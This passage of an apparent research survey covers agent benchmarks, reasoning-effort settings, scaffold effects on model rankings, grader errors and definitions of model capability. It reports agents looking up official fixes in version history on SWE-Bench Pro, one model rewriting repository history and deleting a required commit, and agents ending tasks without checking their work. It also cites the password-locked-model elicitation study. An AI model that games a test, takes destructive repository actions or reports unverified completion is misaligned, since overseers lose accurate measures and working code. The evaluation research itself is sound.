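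| GPT-5.6-luna | 49.4 → 70.8 | 38.6 → 84.1 | 47.7 → 56.8 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 65.2 → 74.2 | 56.8 → 72.7 | 50.0 → 61.4 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 76.4 → 82.0 | 61.4 → 77.3 | 59.1 → 59.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.3 → 75.3 | 54.5 → 79.5 | 56.8 → 50.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 71.9 → 71.9 | 65.9 → 70.5 | 54.5 → 43.2 |
| Inkling | 31.5 → 37.1 | 18.2 → 65.9 | 25.0 → 54.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 77.5 → 73.0 | 65.9 → 93.2 | 54.5 → 70.5 |
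| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 56.2 → 69.7 | 59.1 → 84.1 | 54.5 → 72.7 |

The two SWE-Bench Pro columns differ because each original task came with its project's full version history, where an agent could find the official fix. GPT-5.6-sol read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at extra-high effort. Sun and colleagues made a corrected version without the history and with restricted internet access. In that version, the average gain from effort fell from 26 points to 8, close to the 9-point average on Terminal-Bench. Most of the original gain apparently came from looking up answers, although the internet restrictions may also have blocked some legitimate searches.

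Stronger evidence that effort helps comes from repeated runs on DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming tasks. Each model attempted every task four times at each effort level, and Sun and colleagues estimated how often at least one of two attempts would succeed. That rate rose from 2.8% at low effort to 70.6% at extra-high effort for GPT-5.6-luna, and from 59.6% to 79.9% for GPT-5.6-sol. The smallest gain among five models was 8.8 percentage points, for GLM-5.2 between high and max effort.

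Sun and colleagues also looked for tasks that a model solved at one effort level but failed at a higher one. Going from high to extra-high effort on Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6-sol gained five tasks and lost eight. If effort made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur more than half the time. With one run per level, some losses are inevitable. A task with the same success probability p at both levels has a probability of

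p(1 − p)

of being solved at the lower level and failed at the higher one, which is 25% when p is 0.5. In the repeated runs, losses occurred at rates comparable to chance, so they do not show that higher effort makes particular tasks harder.

A model with reasoning switched off does not always do worse than the same model at low effort. Claude Sonnet 5 completed 75.3% of Terminal-Bench tasks with thinking off, the same share as at extra-high effort and 18 points more than at low effort. On competition mathematics, it scored 79.7% with thinking off and 72.3% at low effort. Each mathematics attempt was a single call, so the model could not compensate by taking more steps. It probably reasoned in its visible answer instead. Agents can also compensate by taking more steps. On tasks it solved at every setting, GPT-5.6-luna averaged 21.5 calls with reasoning off and 5.4 at low effort.

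Higher effort does not help on every kind of task. *TuringSpace* (2026) reran 125 interactive visual puzzles at every effort level for four models, and only some of them improved. In a comparison of ten models at medium effort, the stronger models devoted a larger share of their thinking to hard tasks but did not think more overall. This suggests that how a model divides its thinking between tasks may matter more than the total amount. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) tested Kimi K3 at four effort levels on four benchmarks and found that success did not always rise with effort.

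### How more thinking can lower a score

An agent can think about what an action would do instead of taking it and seeing the result. *The Danger of Overthinking* (Cuadron, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines overthinking as relying too much on internal reasoning while failing to seek or use feedback from the environment, and describes three patterns. In analysis paralysis, the agent keeps extending its plan but makes little progress. In rogue actions, it sends several dependent actions at once, as if each had already succeeded. In premature disengagement, it ends the task based on its own prediction of the outcome, without checking it.

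A programming agent might, for example, suspect that a test fails because of a missing file. It could check this in one step by running the test. If it instead reasons through three possible repairs, they all depend on a guess about the error message, and the reasoning that follows is useless if the guess is wrong.

Cuadron and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate 4,018 trajectories from SWE-bench Verified for overthinking on a scale from 0 to 10, without telling it whether the attempts had succeeded. Reasoning models received ratings nearly three times as high as other models did. Trajectories with higher ratings succeeded less often, but this does not establish that overthinking caused the failures, since a hard task can lead to both long planning and failure.

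More reasoning can still help overall. OpenAI's o1 fixed 29.1% of the problems at high effort and 21.0% at low effort. When Cuadron and colleagues took two low-effort attempts at each problem and kept the one with the lower overthinking rating, the success rate rose to 27.3%. The ratings therefore helped identify good attempts, whether or not overthinking caused the bad ones.

Higher effort can also make an agent run out of money or time. In Sun and colleagues' SWE-Bench Pro test, a working fix counted as a failure if the attempt cost more than $5, and Terminal-Bench tasks have time limits. Long reasoning can also fill the context window, the amount of text a model can take in. In *Argo-Bench*, all 65 runs that exhausted the context window came from Qwen 3.8 Max, which has a shorter window than the other models. A tester who counts the attempts that reached each limit can tell whether the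 agent ran out of money, time or context, or made worse decisions.

Response time matters most when the environment keeps changing while the model thinks. *LOLPlay* (2026) tests agents in one such environment, the video game *League of Legends*. Across 36 tasks, every model reached its best success rate at low effort, sometimes tied with another setting. GPT-6 Astra took more than twice as long to respond at high effort as at low, and it completed a third fewer tasks. The delay is a plausible cause of the drop, but the experiment does not isolate its effect. Another model, Sol, responded more slowly at medium effort than at high.

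Stopping too early may have contributed to the agents' airline results on HAL. Claude Opus 4.1's run cost $140 with high reasoning and $180 without reasoning, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's cost $35 with high reasoning and $42 without. Reasoning adds tokens to each step, so the lower costs suggest that the agents took fewer steps. This is consistent with stopping early, but the cost totals do not show why the attempts ended.

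Extra effort can also lead an agent to do damage. In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent has to clean up a code repository. At max effort, GLM-5.2 did more checking but also rewrote the repository's history, which removed a commit that the grader required. Its lower-effort attempt passed. Sun and colleagues found that agents at higher effort checked their own work more, whether they passed or failed the task, but such checks help only if they cover what the grader will test.

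### More steps or longer thoughts

A tester with a fixed number of tokens can let the agent either think longer before each action or take more actions. *Thinking vs. Doing* (Shen, Bai and colleagues, 2025) compared these options on 62 of WebArena's website tasks. The agent used Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, prompted to reason. That prompting had already raised its success rate from 14.8% to 23.8%.

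To get more steps, Shen and colleagues asked the agent to check again after it declared the task finished, then let it continue. To get longer thoughts, they told it up to four times to wait and think again before an action. A third method sampled three, five or seven possible actions at each step and chose the most common one.

Asking the agent to check finished tasks again raised success to at least 28%. With longer thoughts, success levelled off at around 26%, and voting on actions helped least despite using the most compute. The difference between 28% and 26% is about one task out of 62, so a larger test is needed to confirm the ranking. The agent's behaviour is consistent with the ranking, though, since it changed its action about 25% of the time when asked to check a finished task and 15% of the time when asked to think again before acting.

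Shen and colleagues explain the difference by arguing that a longer thought only rearranges information the agent already has, while another click can reveal a new page. For example, an agent that is looking for the cheapest hotel and has opened one listing can't learn the price of the next by thinking longer about the first. Extra steps can also do harm. When repeatedly asked to check its answer, the agent sometimes replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

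The effort setting on a newer model changes both how long it thinks before each action and how many steps it takes. On SWE-Bench Pro tasks that it solved at every level, GPT-5.6-sol averaged 14.7 calls at low effort and 28.4 at extra-high. Its effort curve therefore doesn't show how much of the benefit came from thinking longer before each action. A tester could separate the two by varying the effort level and the maximum number of steps independently.

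### Keeping or discarding reasoning between turns

Unlike ReAct thoughts, a reasoning model's earlier reasoning may be missing from the next request. For example, a programming agent might reason that two files cannot contain the bug, then open a third. If the software discards the reasoning, the next request shows that the agent opened the third file but not why it ruled out the other two. The model has to work that out again, and it may reach a different conclusion.

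MiniMax, which makes the reasoning model M2, and OpenAI have both reported higher agent scores when a model is given its earlier reasoning. Both companies were testing their own products. The benefit should depend on the task, since an agent that can read everything it needs from the latest observation loses little without its old reasoning. Keeping the reasoning also takes up context and may preserve a mistaken plan.

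An evaluator can discard reasoning without noticing, because the tool calls still work and the run produces no error. For HAL, Kapoor and colleagues ran OpenAI's models through the company's older completions interface, which they list as a poor configuration and plan to replace. That interface does not give the scaffold the model's hidden reasoning, so the scaffold cannot send it back. The newer Responses interface can carry reasoning from one call to the next. HAL's scores for o3, o4-mini and GPT-5 may therefore be lower than they would have been if the models' reasoning had been kept.

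Discarding reasoning could also make an effort curve look flatter than it should. A model writes more reasoning at high effort, but if the software deletes that reasoning after every tool call, the extra can help only with the next action. To test this, an evaluator would run the same tasks at low and high effort, with reasoning kept and with reasoning discarded. If higher effort raised the score by 10 points with reasoning kept but by only 3 with it discarded, the 7-point difference would be due to the scaffold. The evaluator should also save the exact requests and check that reasoning from one call reaches the next.

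## Do model rankings survive a change of prompt or scaffold?

People often use agent benchmarks to compare two models, and a scaffold that lowers both models' scores equally doesn't affect that comparison. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu et al., 2026) cites results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) on a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified. With SWE-Agent, a scaffold for programming, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% and GPT-5 scored 46%. With HAL's general-purpose agent, they scored 34% and 12%. Both scores were 34 points lower, so Claude's lead stayed at 22 points.

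### The condition for a reversal

The score of model m with prompt p can be written as

S(m, p) = μ + α_m + β_p + γ_mp.

Here μ is the overall average, α_m is the model's average advantage and β_p is the prompt's average effect. The last term, γ_mp, is the extra benefit or harm that this prompt brings to this particular model, which statisticians call an interaction. When two models A and B use the same prompt, μ and β_p cancel out of the difference between them:

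S(A, p) − S(B, p) = (α_A − α_B) + (γ_Ap − γ_Bp).

Suppose model A leads model B by 10 points under one prompt. B can overtake A under another prompt only if the change raises B's score by over 10 points more than A's. A prompt that adds 30 points to both scores keeps the order the same, while one that adds 11 points to B's alone reverses it. The same applies to a change of scaffold.

A reversal is harder to demonstrate than an interaction. An interaction requires the gap between two models to change with the prompt by more than chance would explain. A reversal also requires model A to lead under one prompt and model B under the other, each by more than chance would explain. Several of the studies below have good evidence of an interaction but much weaker evidence of a reversal.

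### Two reorderings on ALFWorld

In Verma and colleagues' 2024 results for ALFWorld, the ranking of models seems to change a lot with the examples in the prompt. With the standard ReAct examples, GPT-4 came last of four models at 23.3%. When the examples contained failed actions, it came second at 50%. The same change raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's score by 16 points and GPT-3.5-Instruct's by 2, and lowered Claude Opus's by 3.

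However, the GPT-3.5 models attempted 134 tasks and the other two only 60. GPT-4 trailed GPT-3.5-Instruct by 21 points with the standard examples (about three standard errors) and led by 3 points with the failure examples (less than half a standard error). GPT-4 caught up with GPT-3.5-Instruct, but these figures are poor evidence that it did better.

GPT-4 and Claude Opus are easier to compare because both attempted 60 tasks. With the standard examples, Claude solved 34 and GPT-4 solved 14. With the failure examples, Claude solved 32 and GPT-4 solved 30, so Claude stayed ahead, but its lead shrank from 20 tasks to 2.

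The act-only results that Bhambri and colleagues added in 2025 clearly reverse the ranking of Claude Opus and GPT-4. Claude Opus led by 56.6% to 26.7% when the examples included thoughts, but GPT-4 led by 70.0% to 43.3% when they didn't. If each model again attempted 60 tasks, which fits the percentages, both gaps are about three standard errors or more.

The reversal probably has more to do with format than with planning, since both models were sensitive to the form of the ReAct prompt. Still, a tester who used only one of these prompts would have chosen the model that does worse under the other.

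### Three newer models on tau-bench

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang et al.) ran three newer models with each of the four agents that come with tau-bench. Each combination attempted the same 15 retail tasks once. Claude Haiku 4.5 was one of the models tested and also played the customer in every run. The table shows average rewards, in which one task is worth 0.067.

| Agent | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
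|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling | 0.733 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Few-shot | 0.733 | 0.533 | 0.600 |
| Act-only | 0.667 | 0.600 | 0.667 |
| ReAct | 0.533 | 0.467 | 0.400 |

GPT-4o beat Haiku with act-only prompting and lost to it with ReAct, by one task each time. Neither model beat Sonnet, though GPT-4o tied with it under act-only prompting. With the few-shot agent, Sonnet's lead over Haiku grew from one task to three. The leaked examples that HAL found were for airline tasks, so that leak does not explain the difference.

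All three models scored lowest with ReAct. This is the most consistent pattern in the table, but an effect that all the models share cannot change their ranking.

The experiment is too small to establish the reversal. When Zhang and colleagues reran Sonnet with the tool-calling agent and the same settings, its score rose from 0.733 to 0.867, a change of two tasks. The swap between GPT-4o and Haiku depends on smaller differences. Paired tests found no significant difference between any model's best and worst agents. With GPT-4o, the tool-calling agent solved six tasks that the ReAct agent failed, and the ReAct agent solved two that the tool-calling agent failed. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 29% of the time.

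The choice of agent accounted for 2.9% of the variation in outcomes and the choice of model for 0.8%. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the method of measurement matters more than the model on these tasks. Both shares are very small, and with only one attempt per task, it is uncertain which is larger.

The four agents differ in more than their prompts. If the model returns a malformed tool call, the tool-calling agent ends the attempt, while the ReAct agent lets the model continue. The comparison between Act-only and ReAct comes closest to changing only the prompt.

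### A formula for how far to trust a ranking

Repeating every test with many more tasks would reduce the chance variation in the tau-bench table, but the ranking might still hold only for the scaffold in use. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, separate these two problems with generalizability theory, a statistical method that divides the variation in scores among its sources, such as pupils, questions and examiners in a school test. For agents, the sources are models, tasks and scaffolds.

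For a benchmark with n_i tasks and n_a scaffolds, the reliability of the model ranking is

σ²_M / (σ²_M + σ²_IM/n_i + σ²_MA/n_a + σ²_e/(n_i n_a)).

The variance σ²_M measures how much models differ when averaged over tasks and scaffolds. σ²_IM measures how much models' relative performance depends on the task, σ²_MA measures how much it depends on the scaffold, and σ²_e is the remaining variation. A reliability of 1 means the measured differences between models would persist with new tasks and scaffolds of the same kind. The average effect of a scaffold does not appear in the formula because it cancels, as β_p did above.

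As the number of tasks grows, the terms that contain n_i shrink to zero. The σ²_MA term stays, so even with unlimited tasks the reliability cannot exceed

σ²_M / (σ²_M + σ²_MA/n_a).

If the two variances are equal, this ceiling is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5 with one scaffold and 1/(1 + 1/4) = 0.8 with four. An evaluator with only one scaffold cannot exceed 0.5 by running more tasks.

Hardy and colleagues estimated these variances from 29,923 attempts in HAL's archive, counting each effort level as a separate model. The reliability of the model ranking ranged from 0.148 to 0.841 across HAL's nine benchmarks. Unlimited tasks would have raised these figures by at most 0.097. On Online Mind2Web, which already has 300 tasks, reliability would have risen only from 0.148 to 0.153. Rankings of fixed combinations of model and scaffold were far more reliable, from 0.935 to 0.994. Such a leaderboard is therefore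 more trustworthy for a developer buying a complete agent than for one choosing a model to build a different scaffold around.

They also define inter-scaffold reliability, which is how closely two scaffolds agree on the standing of the same models on the same tasks. Their estimates ranged from 0.151 on Online Mind2Web to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard. If models' underlying abilities follow a normal distribution, two scaffolds with agreement r put a random pair of models in the same order with probability

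1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

That gives about 55% for Online Mind2Web, barely better than a coin toss, and about 82% for CORE-Bench Hard.

These estimates are very uncertain because HAL used only two or three scaffolds per benchmark. The 95% interval runs from 0.004 to 0.577 for Online Mind2Web and from 0.631 to 0.947 for CORE-Bench Hard. The two benchmarks probably differ, but the true difference could be small.

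Using more kinds of benchmark also makes a ranking more reliable. Hardy and colleagues estimate that spreading a fixed number of tasks over all nine benchmarks, instead of one, would raise reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. They also compared model rankings with four benchmarks outside HAL. Ranking models by average score put about 73% of pairs in the same order as those benchmarks, on average, and ranking them by estimated lasting advantage raised this to about 89%. The size of the improvement is uncertain because three of the four outside benchmarks had only six or seven models in common with HAL. Still, part of a model's advantage seems to carry over to new tasks and scaffolds.

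### What changes besides the prompt

Replacing a scaffold usually changes much more than the prompt. *MedicalHarness* (2026) defines a harness as three procedures: one builds the text that the model receives, one carries out the model's actions and returns the results, and one decides when to stop. A new instruction or worked example affects only the first procedure, which also controls memory by selecting the earlier steps that the model sees. New tools, time limits and retry rules affect the other two.

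Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, tested a change to the prompt alone as well as larger changes. Four open models acted as a customer-service agent for a simulated bank in 156 cases, and each model's score was the share of cases in which it neither broke a rule nor refused something it should have done. The baseline was a ReAct-style loop with the bank's manual in the prompt. One variant differed only in adding 80 harmless entries from the customer's history to the prompt. Scores changed by at most 1.3 points, and the models' ranking stayed the same.

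Another variant replaced the manual in the prompt with a tool for searching it. Qwen3.8-flash-next fell from second place to last, and DeepSeek V4 Flash rose from last to a tie for first. In a third variant, a second copy of the model reviewed each action before the software carried it out, and Qwen came first. Qwen scored 82.1% with the search tool and 93.6% with the reviewer, a larger difference than chance would explain. The evidence that the variants affected the four models differently is weaker (p = 0.07). Huyut treats the changes of rank as a warning about tests that use a single harness.

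The preregistered experiment in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) found much stronger evidence that the benefit of a scaffold depends on the model (p < 0.0001 for the interaction). Five models answered 139 GAIA questions up to three times each with three scaffolds, with reasoning switched off. One scaffold was a standard ReAct loop. Another divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, all played by the same model. The third had the model write a full plan without tools and then carry it out from a fresh prompt.

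On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 69% and 75%, so Opus moved from 13 points behind to 9 ahead. But the Opus figures exclude attempts that failed because the provider returned an error code that the client software could not read. If those attempts count as failures, Opus gains 14 points instead of 28, reaching roughly 70%, and remains behind Gemini.

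The ReAct agent also had a web browser instead of the search tool the others used, and it lacked a text editor. The other two scaffolds had identical tools, so they make a fairer comparison. GPT-5.5 led Gemini by about 3 points in the scaffold with a planner, actor and rater, and trailed it by about 4 in the one where the model planned first. With 86 questions, these differences are too small to establish which model ranks higher.

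Starace predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold. That held for Anthropic's models on the easier questions, where the gap between the best and worst scaffolds was 25 points for Haiku 4.5, 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points respectively, so the strongest of the three depended on the scaffold at least as much as the weakest.

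### Complete harnesses, and why they suit different models

The largest changes come from replacing one finished harness with another. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in four harnesses on three benchmarks. It also tested the GPT model in OpenAI's Codex and the Claude model in Anthropic's Claude Code, for a total of 66 configurations. All used high reasoning effort, but each harness kept its own tools, context management and most of its own limits. For example, PI has four tools, while DeepSeek Harness has 26.

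The table shows how many of 63 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4 the two strongest models solved.

| Harness | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 36 | 31 | +5 |
| openJiuwen | 26 | 34 | −8 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 22 | 33 | −11 |
| PI | 19 | 38 | −19 |

The gap between Claude and GPT changed by 24 tasks, or 38 percentage points, between OpenHands and PI, about three standard errors. GPT's lead in PI is also far beyond chance, but Claude's five-task lead in OpenHands is less than one standard error. There is therefore strong evidence that the gap depends on the harness, but not that the ranking reverses. Results on the other two benchmarks are consistent with this dependence. On both, OpenHands was the most favourable of the four harnesses to Claude relative to GPT, though Claude led in OpenHands on only one of them.

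Li and colleagues also read the trajectories and found a plausible cause: the harnesses handle errors differently. PI puts no time limit on a command unless the model sets one. GPT-6 Astra set a limit on most of its commands, so the lack of a default rarely hurt it, but Kimi K3 often set none. In one task, Kimi K3 had to move text in an image and left the image editor waiting for input. In PI the command never returned, and the attempt ended after 40 minutes with no output. In openJiuwen a similar command timed out after five minutes, and the model then found its mistake, checked the image and passed.

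OpenHands stops an attempt when the agent repeats the same failing action. This ended 48 of Kimi's attempts, after the model kept sending an edit command without the text to insert. Kimi avoided this error in openJiuwen, which has separate tools for writing and editing files. Kimi scored highest in openJiuwen on all three benchmarks.

A prompt could fix some of these problems, for example with an instruction to set a time limit on every command. The experiment compares whole harnesses, so it does not test this. Other failures had nothing to do with the model's behaviour. Provider errors cut off 25 of Kimi's 62 attempts in PI on Terminal-Bench, and all 25 counted as failures.

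Two other studies of complete harnesses also find that the effect differs between models. *SciWorkBench* (2026) tested four models in Claude Code and Codex on scientific work, and neither harness was consistently better. *Harness-Bench* (2026) sorts its tasks by what they require of a harness, to show where a harness's advantage persists and where it reverses. According to Li and colleagues, it found that weaker models depend more on the harness, the opposite of what Starace found for Claude Opus on harder questions. Zhang and colleagues point out that *Harness-Bench* ran each combination of task, model and harness only once.

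Single runs are a weakness here because results also vary between runs of the same configuration. Liu cites an earlier result from *What Does a Harness Buy?*, in which changing a coding agent's harness altered about as many task outcomes as rerunning the same configuration. Li and colleagues also counted one run per task.

### Close models change places more often

Li and colleagues' results also show how often reversals occur. The table counts how many of the ten possible pairs of the five models change order at least once across the four harnesses. It also gives the range from best to worst model within a harness.

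| Benchmark | Best to worst model, in points | Pairs that change order |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 43 to 54 | 2 of 10 |
| ALE-CLI, professional work | 8 to 15 | 5 of 10 |
| TUA-Bench, general terminal use | 4 to 15 | 6 of 10 |

Most pairs of models with very different scores kept their order. On Terminal-Bench, for example, Claude, GPT and GLM-5.3 beat Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in every harness. At least half of the pairs with close scores switched order, but many of those switches are probably due to chance, since a pair with almost equal scores has four opportunities to switch.

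In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 on 50 programming tasks with three harnesses, and the two models ranked in the same order with each. The harnesses used almost the same prompts but differed in their tools, context handling and retry rules. Changing the harness moved a model's pass rate by 0 to 8 points.

| Harness | Qwen 3.6 Plus | MiniMax M2.5 | Qwen's lead |
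|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 10 points |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 4 points |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 46% | 4 points |

Moving from Goose to OpenCode raised MiniMax's pass rate by 8 points and Qwen's by 2, but Qwen had led by 10 points under Goose, so it stayed ahead. The paper's breakdown of failures implies slightly lower pass rates for some combinations of model and harness, but Qwen still leads in all three harnesses. With 50 tasks, none of these leads is large enough to establish that Qwen is the better model.

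Starace describes a larger 2026 study by Ndzomga that covered 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations on eight benchmarks. Absolute scores became harder to predict when the scaffold changed, but the rank order again remained stable. The leading models could still have switched places, because a set of 70 configurations probably includes many pairs that are far apart, and those pairs dominate any overall measure of agreement.

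Zhang, Xu and colleagues chose three models because they were close on a coding leaderboard. They ran each model twice with each of three harnesses (minimal, improved and full) on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The improved harness compresses the context and retries failed tool calls, and the full one also checks the agent's work and can return to an earlier state.

| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
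|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

A different model comes first in each column. With three pairs of models and three pairs of harnesses, there are nine opportunities for a reversal, and six occurred. Six is the maximum, because if two models swap order between two harnesses, their order in the third must match one of those two. However, three equally good models would produce 4.5 reversals on average by chance, and some of the leads are only half a point, which is one attempt in 200.

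Zhang, Xu and colleagues emphasise that scores varied 7.8 times as much between harnesses as between models. Most of that variation cannot affect the ranking, because every model improved with each better harness. Differences between the harnesses' averages account for about 88% of the variation among the nine scores, and differences between the models' averages for about 3%. The remaining 9% or so is interaction, meaning that a change of harness helped some models more than others. The interaction is small, but it is larger than the average differences between the models, so the ranking can reverse from one harness to another.

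### Reversals that came from the grader

Some apparent reversals are unrelated to how well a model works with a scaffold. In a November 2026 audit, Liu examined HAL's archive for tau-bench's airline tasks, where HAL's general-purpose agent had scored 13 points below the tool-calling agent. Liu found that about half of the general-purpose agent's attempts had never reached the grader.

Tau-bench grades an attempt only when the conversation formally ends, either because the agent transfers the customer to a person or because the simulated customer replies with a stop marker. HAL's general-purpose agent usually finished its work, sent a closing message and exited. The simulated customer often did not reply with the marker, so the grader never ran and the software stored a score of zero. The grader ran on 98% of the tool-calling agent's attempts but only 51% of the general-purpose agent's.

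Liu replayed the recorded actions and graded the missing attempts by the benchmark's own rule, without running any model again. The general-purpose agent's success rate rose from 30% to 43%, which closed the gap. The order changed in 48 of the 351 pairs among 27 runs.

The correction also makes the two scaffolds' model rankings more similar. Nine models ran with both scaffolds, and in 35 of the 36 possible pairs, the two models had different scores with the tool-calling agent. With the general-purpose agent, eight of those 35 pairs were in the opposite order in HAL's original scores, and five were after Liu's correction. For example, DeepSeek-V3 beat GPT-4.1 by 38% to 29% with the tool-calling agent but originally trailed it by 17% to 20% with the general-purpose agent. After the correction, it led with the general-purpose agent too, by 37% to 27%. The five remaining reversals may be real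 or due to chance, since each model had only one or two runs of about 41 tasks.

Part of the improvement comes from a lenient rule. On tasks that require no change to the database, the rule passes any attempt that leaves the database unchanged, even if the agent did nothing. On tasks that do require a change, the general-purpose agent's success rate rose less, from 28% to 33%. Liu found the required change in the records of all 23 attempts that newly passed, so HAL had stored those successes as failures. HAL's maintainers reproduced the error and added a warning to the leaderboard.

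This fault may also affect other research that relies on HAL's scores. Hardy and colleagues used HAL's data for the same airline tasks, so their estimate for that benchmark may count missing grades as an interaction between models and scaffolds. The fault would not explain their low figure for Online Mind2Web, a separate benchmark, or the results of Starace and of Li and colleagues, who ran their own tests.

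Correcting a grader's errors can change how models rank. The developers of tau²-bench, the successor to tau-bench, fixed errors in how it graded banking tasks and published the scores from before and after the fix, without rerunning any agent. Liu found that 4 of the 136 pairs of entries changed order and that Gemini 3 Flash rose from ninth place to a tie for fifth.

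## Do the gains show ability the model already had?

A prompt does not change a model's weights, but it can raise the model's score in three main ways. It may trigger an ability the model already had. It may supply information the model lacked, sometimes including the solution itself, which takes very little ability to copy. Or it may lead the model to write intermediate steps, which supply computation that the model cannot do in a single pass (one run through its layers, which produces one token).

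### One agent, three explanations

Suppose an agent in ALFWorld has to heat an apple and put it in the fridge. It fails every attempt until the tester adds one worked example, in which an agent writes thoughts while it heats a mug and puts it in a cabinet. After that it succeeds every time.

If the example worked as a trigger, the model already knew how to do the task but, without the example, did something else, such as giving cooking advice. A one-line instruction to play a text game and reply with commands should then help as much as the example did.

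The example may have helped by supplying information about which commands ALFWorld accepts. To heat an apple, ALFWorld expects the single command "heat apple 1 with microwave 1", which an agent without an example could only guess. The agent may instead have been putting the apple in the microwave and trying to switch the microwave on. If so, a list of command forms should be enough to replace the example.

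If the written steps supplied computation, the agent may have been losing track of which cabinets it had searched until the thoughts in the example led it to keep a running list. In that case, the same example without the thoughts should fail, and telling the agent to keep a list should work.

The agent may also need both the wording of the command and the running list. Adding either one alone would then leave its success rate at zero, and a tester who tries them one at a time would conclude that neither matters. Testing every combination of three ingredients, each present or absent, takes 2³ = 8 prompts.

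Only the gains from the trigger clearly show an ability the model already had. When the prompt supplies missing information, the model could already use the fact but didn't have it. When the gains come from written steps, the answer depends on whether "ability" means what the model can do in a single pass or with as much writing as it needs.

### How much help a prompt may give

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if it would do so under some "reasonable" prompt, one that doesn't itself provide the capability. For translating single French words, asking the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but including a French–English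 dictionary in the prompt is not.

Without such a limit on prompts, the claim that a model would succeed if suitably prompted is almost trivially true, because almost any task has a prompt that contains the answer. A model that can copy text would count as a chess master, since a tester could always put the best move in the prompt.

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin look for the limit in a traditional philosophical view of human ability, that a person can do something if they would do it if they tried. To adapt this view, they define the model as the function its weights compute and treat everything else, including the prompt, sampling method and scaffold, as background conditions. On their account, a model has a capability if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries". They don't assume that models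 have intentions, and say a model "tries" to do a task if aiming at that task is the best explanation of its output.

One example of success without trying is a prompt that tells the model to output 57 whatever the question, followed by a request for 23 + 34. The answer is right only by coincidence. To detect such cases, the tester changes the input in two ways. A model that is adding should give a different answer when 24 replaces 23, and the same answer when "the sum of 23 and 34" replaces "23 + 34". The tester discards outputs that fail this check and measures how often the rest are correct. If most outputs fail, the evidence for the capability is weak.

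A tester could change the apple agent's goal to a potato or its destination to a countertop, which should change the agent's commands. Reordering the list of furniture should not change whether the agent succeeds. An agent that only repeats the worked example will look for the example's mug instead of the object it was assigned.

On this account, worked examples get the model to try the task, while chain-of-thought prompting makes success more likely once it tries. With agents, examples can do both. The agent in the apple task may already be trying to heat the apple, and an example that contains the right command then raises its chance of success.

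Harding and Sharadin argue that their condition also rules out prompts in which the model just repeats what it has been told. A model with a dictionary in its prompt is a harder case, because it passes the basic check: it changes its answer when the French word changes and keeps it when only the phrasing does. To tell looking up from translating, a tester can alter the dictionary so that "chien" means "cat". If the model then answers "cat", it is looking words up. Likewise, a tester could replace "heat" in the worked example with a command that ALFWorld rejects. An agent that copies the bad command is taking its wording from the prompt.

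*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a paper on models that process images as well as text, applies this idea by testing a model without help, with the correct prerequisites for the task, and with false prerequisites. For the apple agent, this would mean measuring its success rate with no command list, a correct list and a false list. A much higher rate with the correct list than with no list would indicate that the agent had lacked information. If the rate were lower with the false list than with no list, the agent would be following the prompt even where it could have done better alone.

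The definition in *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) is stricter in a different way. It averages performance over many prompts and requires the result to hold when the wording changes slightly. An agent that succeeds with only one of six similar examples could have the capability under Greenblatt and colleagues' definition but not under this one.

These definitions also affect comparisons between models. Harding and Sharadin argue that a fair comparison gives each model the prompt that suits it best, because a shared prompt may hold one model back more than another. In Bhambri and colleagues' ALFWorld results, that means comparing GPT-4 without thoughts to Claude Opus with them, and GPT-4 scores higher. This approach requires the tester to search equally hard for the best prompt for each model and to confirm the chosen prompts on new tasks.

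### What written steps can add

Most language models are transformers, which have a fixed number of layers. Each layer can process a long input in parallel, but the number of sequential operations in a single pass doesn't grow with the input's length. Each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next pass, so writing T tokens lets the model do T passes in succession, each of which can build on the last.

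Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much chain of thought adds to what a transformer can compute on an input of length n in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*.

| Intermediate tokens | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | At most the problems in TC⁰, which circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can solve |
| About log n | At most slightly more, and still not whether one point in a directed network leads to another |
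| About n | Anything that requires tracking a fixed number of states through the input |
| A polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

The general result for t(n) intermediate tokens is

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n).

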